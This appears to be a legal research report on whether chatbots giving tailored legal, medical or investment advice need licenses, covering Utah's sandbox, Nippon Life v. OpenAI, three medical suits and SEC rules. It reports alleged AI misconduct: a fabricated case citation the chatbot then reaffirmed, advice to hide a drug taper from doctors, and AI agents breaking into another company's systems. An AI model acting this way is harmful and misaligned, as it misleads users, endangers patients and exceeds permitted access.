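Legal regulators have avoided the problem of legal personality by authorizing the business rather than the software, as financial regulators do with automated investment advisers. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, separate from the one for AI, to firms with nonlawyer owners and to services in which nonlawyers or software help clients. It monitors whether clients get a wrong legal result, lose rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy services they don't need. Arizona's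 Supreme Court went further in January 2021 by permanently dropping its ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms. Each firm with nonlawyer owners must have a lawyer in charge of compliance.

England has applied this approach to a firm built around AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield AI, which helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software can write a polite reminder letter for £2 and prepare the documents for a claim, but the client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other law firms. Philip Young, one of its founders, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample, much like the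 physicians in Utah.

Garfield shows that a regulator can fit AI into existing rules if a firm accepts a narrow task and a license holder takes responsibility. It is weaker evidence that authorization will help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Upsolve's volunteers in New York wanted to help people sued by creditors, whereas Garfield works for creditors, who have a reason to pay for its help because they can expect to recover money.

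### What the FDA covers

In the United States, medical AI may also need federal permission. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. General-purpose chatbots largely avoid this regulation because their developers do not market them for diagnosis, even though people use them for that purpose.

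A 2016 federal law exempts some clinical decision software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them independently, and it must not analyze medical images. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that applies the exemption more generously. The agency no longer plans to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

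The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Nolla's app does this and also analyzes photos to assess a disease, so it seems to fall outside the exemption. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission. Utah can waive only its own rules. But the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal program. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the agency considers the matter outside its purview, which leaves most of the checking to Utah for now.

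Therapy chatbots are in a similar position. The FDA had not authorized any mental health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025. Until the agency authorizes one, Rhode Island's exemption for FDA-cleared tools will not help companies that make therapy chatbots.

Federal law also allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only when a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed them, which may be one reason Utah keeps a physician's name on each prescription. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the FDA had authorized it and the state allowed it to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

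### Can regulators keep up?

The most serious objection to licensing AI is that passing a test is weak evidence about how the next version will perform. In the case of Utah's Doctronic pilot, Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious. The change may well be an improvement, but the 91 percent agreement rate came from the more cautious system, and one that approves more borderline cases might agree with physicians less often. The original phases in the pilot agreement depend on patient numbers and benchmarks, so a new version does not automatically return the pilot to full review.

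Supporters can reply that regulators already know how to handle planned updates. The FDA lets a device maker describe future changes and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application. A licensing board could do the same and require a return to supervised use after larger changes. This would work fairly well for an acne app that chooses from a fixed list. It would be harder if the app relied on another company's general-purpose model, because that company might change the model without knowing what the app needs.

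Regulators may also lack staff and expertise. A JAMA Internal Medicine editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, raises this problem, along with the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for a system. In Utah, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant submits a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, officials test the product, outside experts review it, and officials then meet with the applicant every month. A small office can do this much work for a few narrow products, but probably not for hundreds. Utah also plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators, and Bressman and colleagues would rely on hospitals with AI expertise. Both ideas would spread the work, but the evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they judge.

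Companies also need a reason to apply for a license. Doctronic and Nolla need Utah's permission because a pharmacy won't fill a prescription from an ordinary chatbot. A company whose product only gives advice gains much less from a license, since people can already ask ChatGPT about acne and buy the drugstore treatment it recommends. Licensing would therefore cover most AI advice only if states also restricted advice from unlicensed systems, and those restrictions would face the same free-speech challenges as the therapy bans.

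## Does a chatbot that gives tailored legal or medical advice practice a profession?

A state that wants to restrict unlicensed advice has to decide what counts as advice. Courts usually ask whether the answer requires professional knowledge and whether the adviser applies that knowledge to one person's facts. A textbook on epilepsy contains medical knowledge but concerns no particular patient. A friend who tells someone to get more sleep is talking about a particular person but needs no training to do it. Telling a patient how fast to cut a benzodiazepine dose meets both conditions.

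Almost any useful answer about law or medicine takes some professional knowledge, so most disputes are about whether the advice is tailored to a particular person. In 1967 New York's highest court considered *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestselling book of do-it-yourself legal forms and instructions by Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer. The court let Dacey keep selling it because he was addressing the public and had not advised any particular reader. In 1978 Florida's Supreme Court was stricter with Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service for people getting divorced. She could sell them forms and type in what they had written, but she could not tell them which forms they needed or how best to fill them in.

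Software falls between Dacey's book and Brumbaugh's service. Its publisher writes it for everyone and never meets the user, but the program tailors the document to each user's answers.

### What courts made of earlier software

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program from the late 1990s, came with more than 100 legal forms, including wills, leases and premarital agreements. Users answered questions about matters such as marital status and children, and the program marked the documents that seemed most suitable and adapted them to the answers. A Texas committee that polices unauthorized practice sued the publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled that selling the program was practicing law, despite the publisher's disclaimer, because the program did more than print blank forms with instructions.

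The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. It declared that selling software is not the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban on the program. The exemption is still in force and does not depend on how the software works. OpenAI could therefore try to rely on it in Texas, but would have to show that its notice is conspicuous enough.

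In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company had practiced law through a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Jayson Reynoso typed in his debts and property. The software decided where each item belonged on the official forms, chose which property he could keep from his creditors, and added legal citations. The company argued that customers were preparing their own papers, but the judges held that the company had prepared them through its software. They considered this the practice of law partly because the company boasted of its legal expertise on the site, and they limited their holding on the practice of law to the facts of the case.

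In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online. Customers answered a questionnaire, the software filled in a document, and employees checked it for spelling, consistency and completeness. The federal judge saw little difference between this and a lawyer who interviews a client and then writes the document. But Missouri let nonlawyers sell blank forms, and the judge put weight on the work of LegalZoom's employees, not on the use of the internet. The judge refused to throw out most of the case, and the parties settled before trial.

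Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. Smartlaw, a service from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, assembles contracts from prewritten passages according to the user's answers. Hamburg's bar association sued to stop it. German law restricts work on another person's specific affairs if that work requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court held that Smartlaw did no such examination. It reasoned that the publisher had worked out typical situations in advance, as in a detailed formbook, and that users did not expect anyone to examine their own case.

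The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, avoided the question of whether a chatbot was practicing law when it acted against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer." The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in early 2025, the company had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. Because the case was about an untested advertising claim, DoNotPay could have kept giving the same answers under a more modest description.

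These rulings don't establish a single rule, and none of them fits a language model well. In all the questionnaire products, people had written the questions and the rules in advance, which is why the German court could compare Smartlaw to a formbook. Nobody at OpenAI writes ChatGPT's answer to a lease dispute in advance. ChatGPT takes the facts in whatever order the user gives them, picks out those that seem to matter and composes a response, which is closer to what a lawyer does than what any questionnaire does. But OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a bankruptcy expert, and no employee checks each document before the user gets it. Such marketing and checks counted against the companies in *Reynoso* and *Janson*, so OpenAI can fairly say that the reasoning in those cases doesn't fully apply to it.

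### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first important test for a general-purpose chatbot began on March 4, 2026, when the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. This account of Graciela Dela Torre's dealings with ChatGPT comes from the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) unless another source is cited.

Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, and Nippon Life provided the company's group disability cover. Some reports wrongly say she worked for the insurer. She filed a claim in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life stopped paying in 2021, she sued, and they settled in January 2024. She gave up all her claims in exchange for a payment, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

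When her attorney told her a year later that the case could not be reopened, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly said yes. She fired her attorneys and asked ChatGPT to help undo the settlement. It drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court set aside a final judgment on grounds such as fraud or new evidence. The motion argued that her attorneys had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only later. The judge denied it in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the case.

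She then submitted 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case. In a second lawsuit, which she had begun against two other companies and then extended to Nippon Life, she filed 44 motions and other requests. In one of them, she asked the court to make Nippon Life's lawyer prove that an accident had incapacitated him, although the judge had already granted him extra time. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of these filings.

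One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. No such decision exists, and the cited pages contain other cases. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, it answered yes and gave the same citation and year. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so the model may have garbled a genuine case. That would make the error harder for someone like Dela Torre to catch, because a quick search for the name would have found the real case.

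Nippon Life makes three claims:

- Tortious interference with a contract: OpenAI knowingly got Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- Abuse of process: OpenAI helped her use court procedures to harass the insurer.
- Unlicensed practice of law: OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave her legal advice and drafted her papers without a license.

The plaintiff wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. Depending on its wording, the order could affect every ChatGPT user in the state who asks about a lease.

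Nippon Life is an unusual plaintiff because rules on unauthorized practice mainly protect the person who gets the advice, and the insurer was that person's opponent. But the rules also protect courts from incompetent filings, and the insurer can at least show a loss. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for practicing without a license, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show a loss.

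The complaint also contains facts that help OpenAI. On January 3, 2025, four days before she allegedly began using ChatGPT for legal help, Dela Torre wrote to her attorney that she wanted to challenge the settlement, so it is hard to argue that the chatbot gave her the idea. Nippon Life has a better argument about the volume of her filings. She had no legal training and claimed to have trouble using her hands, and the insurer says she could never have filed so much without software to write it.

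### Is ChatGPT a helper or a tool?

OpenAI asked the judge on May 15, 2026 to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports two main arguments. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill." It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so, and that the quality of her arguments was for the judges in her own cases to assess.

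The quoted words come close to a definition that the Illinois Supreme Court gave in 1931, in a case about a bank that had been doing legal work. Under that definition, a person, firm or corporation practices law by giving advice or a service that requires any degree of legal knowledge or skill. The wording is awkward for OpenAI because it covers corporations and depends on what the service requires rather than how the provider performs it. Choosing grounds under Rule 60(b) requires legal knowledge when a human does it, so OpenAI would have to persuade the judge that this changes when a model produces the text by predicting words.

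Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too," because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice and also describes it as a program that merely predicts text. Both descriptions can be true, since a calculator is useful without understanding arithmetic. But the more a company stresses how useful its chatbot's legal drafts are, the harder it is to say that the drafts involve no legal skill.

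The argument from self-representation is better. Everyone agrees that Dela Torre could write her own motions, and a law library could have lent her a book on how to do it. Kalish points out that the self-representation exemption covers only the litigant, so an unlicensed friend who wrote the motions for her would clearly be breaking the law. OpenAI replies that only Dela Torre and a tool were involved. Both arguments therefore depend on whether ChatGPT is more like the friend or the book. Like the book, it has no relationship with her and no stake in the case, but it also read her attorney's letter and drafted a response to her situation, as a friend might.

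According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that if ChatGPT is a tool, OpenAI is responsible for it as its maker. The insurer argues that the way OpenAI trained the model shows an intent to interfere, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon Life also cites OpenAI's own report on an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The insurer says OpenAI's description of those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal contradicts its portrayal of ChatGPT as a mere word predictor. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome.

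The Hugging Face evidence seems irrelevant. A model can persistently pursue a goal in a test without intending to break a disability settlement. The claim about unlicensed practice also doesn't require such intent, since a human who gives bad legal advice with good motives is still practicing law.

Two federal courts decided a related question in February 2026, and both rulings help OpenAI somewhat. In New York, Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege does not protect a defendant's chats with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because the privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional. In Michigan, a magistrate judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman who was representing herself, reasoning that AI programs are tools, not persons. Neither judge had to decide whether the company that makes such a tool is practicing law. Under the New York ruling, users can get something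 much like a lawyer's advice, but without a lawyer's confidentiality.

Eran Kahana, a lawyer who has written about legal software since 2011, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that a system crosses the line when it moves from comparative information to "a tailored legal conclusion" about one user's situation. In his milder example, a phone assistant compares a used-car warranty with those of thirteen other dealers and tells the buyer not to expect a better one. That comes close to the line, but no lawyer does such work for car buyers, and the answer helps them. He thinks ChatGPT crossed the line when it told Dela Torre that her attorney was wrong.

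ChatGPT's answer about gaslighting may be the wrong example of practicing law. According to the complaint, the answer concerned how the attorney treated the user's feelings, and a friend could have said the same without practicing law. The motion is a much clearer example, because ChatGPT matched her story to particular grounds in a federal rule and wrote the argument. Illinois courts have long counted preparing court papers for others as legal practice.

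Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar conclusion using a Minnesota test, under which an attorney-client relationship forms when someone gets legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. She thinks a human in ChatGPT's place would probably have been practicing without a license. The test fits imperfectly because the Minnesota case was about a licensed lawyer, who had told a woman she had no claim. OpenAI would also argue that a reasonable person does not rely on a program whose terms tell users not to. That argument is weaker for January 2025 if, as Nippon Life alleges, OpenAI did not rule out tailored legal advice until October 2025.

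Kahana would rather treat the case as one about a defective product. A court could then ask whether OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse to give such conclusions, without deciding whether software can practice law. That would make the case easier to decide but leave open whether licensing law applies to chatbots.

The judge had not ruled on OpenAI's motion when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026. No court has yet decided whether the Illinois licensing laws cover a general-purpose chatbot.

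### Why the choice of Illinois statute matters

The older of Illinois's two statutes, the Attorney Act, begins "No person shall be permitted to practice" without a license. Legislators wrote it with individuals in mind. In an early case under the act, in 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. Legislators passed the second statute, which bars corporations from practicing law, in 1917, after corporations had begun competing with lawyers for business. Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit for a suit against OpenAI, but Nippon Life did not plead it.

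That choice helps OpenAI's defense. Arguing that ChatGPT is not a person would gain OpenAI little under the 1917 act, because that law is about what a corporation provides, and OpenAI is a corporation. Under the Attorney Act, the word "person" becomes a real obstacle to the claim. The Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* notes that the complaint targets OpenAI as the developer and operator to get around this obstacle, and considers the core legal question to be whether that works.

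Nippon Life has a reasonable argument. A general Illinois rule on reading statutes allows "person" to include corporations, and the 1931 decision applied the idea of practicing law to a bank. *Reynoso*, though decided in another state under a different statute, treated a company as the author of its software's output. But the Attorney Act refers to anyone "holding himself or herself out" as providing legal services, which suggests a human being. The legislature would also hardly have needed a separate act for corporations if the Attorney Act already covered them.

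A dismissal on this ground would therefore mean only that Nippon Life had sued under the wrong act. Another plaintiff could sue under the 1917 act. A victory for Nippon Life under the Attorney Act would matter more, because many states have similar wording about a "person" who practices without a license.

### Three medical suits against OpenAI

The problem of the word "person" is easier to resolve in medicine, at least in California, where the Medical Practice Act defines the word to include corporations but allows only human beings to hold a license. The act forbids an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition. Three plaintiffs have accused OpenAI of breaking California law or practicing medicine without a license, and all three complain about advice for one patient.

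According to the summary in ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, Winters, the Florida pastor who sued in July 2026, began asking ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about his chronic health problems in June 2024. It allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a "personalized recovery plan." It told him repeatedly that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and tender groin were not serious. In July 2025 he had the embolism, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

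If those allegations are right, ChatGPT named the patient's illness, planned its treatment and judged which symptoms to ignore. That is most of what a doctor provides at an office visit, and it would count as advice under any version of the test. Winters's eight claims include unauthorized practice of medicine, defective design and one against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. He also wants the court to require that ChatGPT refuse all diagnosis and treatment, which would go much further than compensating him.

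The second suit resembles the benzodiazepine question from the start of this report, but involves a different drug. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued in California in late October. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also say it advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). It allegedly told her to continue even after she had seizures (Gueta, 2026, *Don't Tell the Doctor*, ynet, in Hebrew). OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention.

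California is fairly tolerant of unlicensed healers. Since 2003 it has let people such as herbalists treat clients without a medical license if they disclose in writing that they are not doctors. But the exemption does not cover anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed, or who willfully diagnoses and treats a condition in a way that risks serious harm. What Wan's parents allege fits the first exclusion almost exactly. A human herbalist who had written the same schedule could not have relied on the exemption, even if the client had signed a disclaimer.

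In the third case, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that a man accuses OpenAI of violating California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health. Medical advice is harder to identify here than with a drug schedule. Telling someone that a particular medicine suits his depression is plainly medical, but self-help books also suggest going for walks and writing down worries, and a chatbot that does so is giving the same kind of advice even when it responds to what he has just said about himself.

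Location complicates at least one of these suits. States usually treat medicine as practiced where the patient is, which is why MacDonald needed a New Jersey license to see a patient there. Winters lives in Florida but relies on California's licensing law. OpenAI may argue that if it practiced medicine at all, it did so in Florida. Winters can answer that the company designs and runs ChatGPT from San Francisco.

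### How a licensing statute can help prove negligence

A patient who sues over bad advice normally has to show that the adviser was careless. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a broken statute can do part of that work. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent.
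4. The victim is one of the people the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can still rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Winters can make a good case on most of these points if the court accepts that ChatGPT's answers amounted to practicing medicine. Licensing laws exist to protect patients from incompetent diagnosis, and he says he was a patient who received one. Causation is harder to prove. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical license treated a woman who then became paralyzed, and the trial judge let the jury treat the missing license as evidence of negligence. New York's highest court ordered a new trial. A license would not have changed the treatment he gave, so the patient had to prove that he had used less skill than a qualified practitioner would have.

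New York's legislature later changed that rule for unlicensed medical practice, but the reasoning is still persuasive elsewhere. If a court in California follows it, Winters will have to show that a competent doctor would have given different advice. He may well be able to, because lying still for long periods raises the risk of blood clots, and tenderness in the groin can be a sign of one. But the statute would then help him little, since he would still have had to prove that the advice was bad.

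Licensing law can still help him by setting the standard of care. The court in *Brown* accepted that someone who practices medicine without a license must meet the standard of a qualified practitioner. If ChatGPT practiced medicine, a jury would compare its answers with a doctor's. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue for a lower standard, such as what a reasonable person expects from a general information service.

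Winters also invokes AB 489, California's title law for AI, but he had his embolism three months before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI can hardly have been negligent for breaking a law that did not yet exist. The law could still support his request for an order about what ChatGPT does now.

### Three prompts about an antidepressant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help three times over a week. They first ask why doctors take people off antidepressants gradually. Next, they say they have taken 100 milligrams of sertraline for two years and feel fine, and ask whether they could stop. Finally, they ask the chatbot to write a week-by-week plan for coming off the drug, starting on Monday.

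An answer to the first prompt is general information, like that in a library book. An answer to the second could be information or advice, because the test applies to the answer and not to the prompt. A chatbot that explains what doctors consider before stopping the drug, and what withdrawal feels like, is still giving information. If it replies that two good years are long enough and the user can stop, it has made a judgment about one patient. The third prompt is difficult to answer without giving advice. The chatbot could describe a published schedule as an example, but a plan that starts from this user's dose on Monday is meant for this user to follow.

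The four views on licensing treat the prompts differently.

| View | Why do doctors taper? | Could I stop? | Write me a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep professional work with licensed people | The chatbot may answer | It may explain, but a clinician must make the judgment | A clinician must approve the plan |
| Ban only false claims | It may answer | It may answer if it claims no license | It may answer if it claims no license |
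| Rely on general law | It may answer | It may answer, and the company risks a lawsuit if the advice is careless | The same, with a greater risk of injury and so of a lawsuit |
| Authorize AI systems | It may answer without authorization | Only an authorized system may make the judgment | Only a system with authority to change doses may write it |

The second and third views don't need the distinction between information and advice, which is an advantage because courts have agreed on it so little. Under the title approach, the outcome depends on whether the chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist, as in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. Under general law, it depends on whether someone was hurt and why. The other two views depend entirely on the distinction, which is least clear for prompts like the second, and those are probably the kind people ask most.

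The line between information and advice is even less clear in a conversation. ChatGPT takes earlier messages in a chat into account, as Nippon Life notes in its complaint. If a user mentioned on Tuesday that they take a blood thinner, the answer to a general-sounding question on Thursday may reflect that. A regulator who read only Thursday's exchange would consider the answer information, but might consider it advice after reading the whole chat.

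Drawing the line where Kahana does could also discourage useful warnings. Sertraline can raise the risk of bleeding in someone who takes a blood thinner. A chatbot that warns a user about this combination is helping them, but it is also applying medical knowledge to one person's facts. To make its answers easier to defend as general information, a company could train its model to ignore what users say about themselves, which would make the answers more dangerous for this user. A better rule would let a chatbot use personal facts to warn people and send them to a doctor, but leave decisions about changing treatment to the doctor. California's exemption for unlicensed healers is somewhat similar, because it lets them talk to clients about their health but not tell them to stop a prescribed drug.

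## How financial-advice law treats software

The word "person" is a serious obstacle for Nippon Life in Illinois but causes almost no trouble in finance. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the main federal law on investment advice, defines a person as a human being or a company, and normally the company registers. The company owes clients the same duties whether an employee or a program writes its recommendations. Companies have sold investment advice from software on these terms for more than fifteen years.

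### Who counts as an investment adviser

The Act covers anyone who meets three conditions:

1. They receive compensation.
2. They are in the business of advising others.
3. Their advice concerns the value of securities, or whether to buy or sell them.

Securities include stocks, bonds and funds, but not an ordinary savings account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, interprets the conditions broadly. Under 1987 SEC staff guidance, any economic benefit can count as compensation, even if the client pays no separate fee. A firm is in the business of advising if it gives specific advice more than rarely.

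Registering as an investment adviser is much easier than getting a medical license. A firm files a public form about its fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record, appoints a chief compliance officer, and keeps records that examiners can inspect. Nobody tests whether its advice is good. States generally require an exam for individuals who advise clients, but not for algorithms.

The more important protection is an adviser's fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put a client's interests before its own. According to the SEC, this includes a duty of care, which requires the adviser to understand a client's goals before recommending anything, and a duty of loyalty, which requires it to disclose its conflicts of interest in full. Clients cannot waive the fiduciary duty entirely.

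The Act exempts publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications of "general and regular circulation." Christopher Lowe's case settled the scope of that exemption. The SEC revoked his firm's registration in 1981 because he had several convictions, one of them for taking an investment client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters for thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

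The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The majority concluded that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice and the exemption protected his newsletters as long as his communications with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal." Every subscriber got the same text, as every reader of Dacey's probate book did. Three justices thought that Lowe did count as an adviser but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters.

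### A robo-adviser and a chatbot

An automated investment service, or robo-adviser, asks clients about their age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, then picks a portfolio of funds and adjusts it over time. It meets all three conditions because it charges a fee, is in the business of giving advice, and chooses securities. The publisher exemption doesn't apply because the portfolio depends on the client's answers. An SEC rule lets such advisers register with the agency whatever their size, if they work only through a website or app whose software generates the advice. Courts have split over questionnaire software that produces wills and contracts, but such software is routine in finance.

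Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber writes that they are 34, have $20,000 and want to buy a home in five years. The chatbot tells them to put $14,000 into a fund of short-term government bonds and the rest into a stock index fund. This is advice about securities, and the subscriber pays OpenAI, although not specifically for that advice. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such exchanges are rare, because its *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month bring ChatGPT questions about budgeting, investments and similar matters.

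OpenAI's best defense is probably the publisher exemption, but an answer based on one user's age, savings and plans is hard to call impersonal. The company could reply that the *Lowe* majority meant relationships between people, and that a user who knows they are talking to software has no such relationship. I think the SEC would have the better argument, since robo-advisers have no human relationship with their clients either. The case for treating OpenAI as an adviser looks stronger than the case that it practices law, but no court has tested it. If the subscriber had asked which credit card to pay off first, the Act would not apply at all.

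### What AI companies say about their finance features

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT. The chatbot can see balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI calls the resulting guidance "more personal and complete" but says it does not replace professional financial advice. Its terms of use forbid using ChatGPT for tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks those terms are meant to shift responsibility to users. The terms may help OpenAI if a user sues, but whether a firm is legally an adviser depends on what it does for pay, regardless of any disclaimer.

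Anthropic was more cautious with a similar feature in November. Its *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) states that the feature "isn't designed to give investment advice," and the design partly supports this. Claude can read an investment account's balance but not its holdings or trades, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). It therefore cannot tell from the linked account whether a user has put everything into one company's stock, but the user can still type that in and ask what to do.

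Anthropic also sells a version of Claude to financial advisers. Jonathan Pelosi, its head of financial services, said that users "won't explicitly get investment advice from Claude." Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic has built a Claude tool for financial advisers* that avoiding explicit advice may not be enough under European Union law. That law regulates personal recommendations, and the EU's securities regulator holds that a firm can present an investment as suitable for someone without saying so explicitly. The regulator also counts automated systems as advisers.

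A smaller company, Era, chose to register. Its connector lets Claude and other AI agents work with a user's finances. For paying customers, the adviser of record is a subsidiary registered with the SEC, and Era accepts that responsibility for the advice lies with the company, "not with the AI." So a language model can operate within existing law if a firm accepts an adviser's duties.

### How the SEC has treated automated advice

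SEC staff confirmed in February 2017 that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary duties as other advisers. Their guidance dealt mostly with problems that arise when a client never talks to a human. Under the guidance, a firm should explain what its algorithm assumes and how much people oversee it. The firm's questionnaire should collect enough information and catch contradictions, such as when a client who cannot bear losses picks an aggressive portfolio. The firm should also test the software before using it and monitor it afterward.

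The SEC has enforced these duties. In 2018 it fined Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, $250,000. Wealthfront had told clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, which are trades that can cancel a tax benefit, but it did not. Wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts in its tax-saving program. In 2022 Charles Schwab paid $187 million over its automated portfolios. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of their money stayed in cash, but it had set the amounts to earn money for itself. Both companies settled without admitting the findings.

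The Schwab case is relevant to chatbots because software can follow its instructions perfectly and still serve the company at the client's expense. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers that use technology to predict or guide investors' behavior to eliminate or neutralize any conflict that put the firm's interests first. Existing law often lets them disclose such conflicts instead. Critics complained that the proposal's definition of technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) notes that the SEC withdrew the proposal and several others in June 2025.

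The SEC's cases over AI have mostly been about false claims. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in AI that picked investments, which it could not do, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor." In October 2026, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief named two kinds of AI fraud that staff look for: schemes that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. Neither category covers a chatbot that gives poor investment advice without deceiving anyone.

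### What regulators said in 2026

The SEC has not decided whether a general-purpose chatbot must register. In a February 2026 speech quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*, Brian Daly, who directs the agency's investment management division, asked about an AI model, "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" He also asked how the agency would supervise it. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's position on advice from AI agents. They were worried about investor protection and developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

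The message is clearer for firms that have already registered. By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that examiners now ask how firms train and supervise employees who use AI.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, takes a similar approach. In its 2026 oversight report, it told brokers that its rules apply whatever technology they use. It also warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that a firm might be unable to reconstruct an agent's reasoning. But FINRA has authority only over its members, so a brokerage has to supervise a chatbot it gives customers, but FINRA doesn't protect someone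 who asks ChatGPT about a stock.

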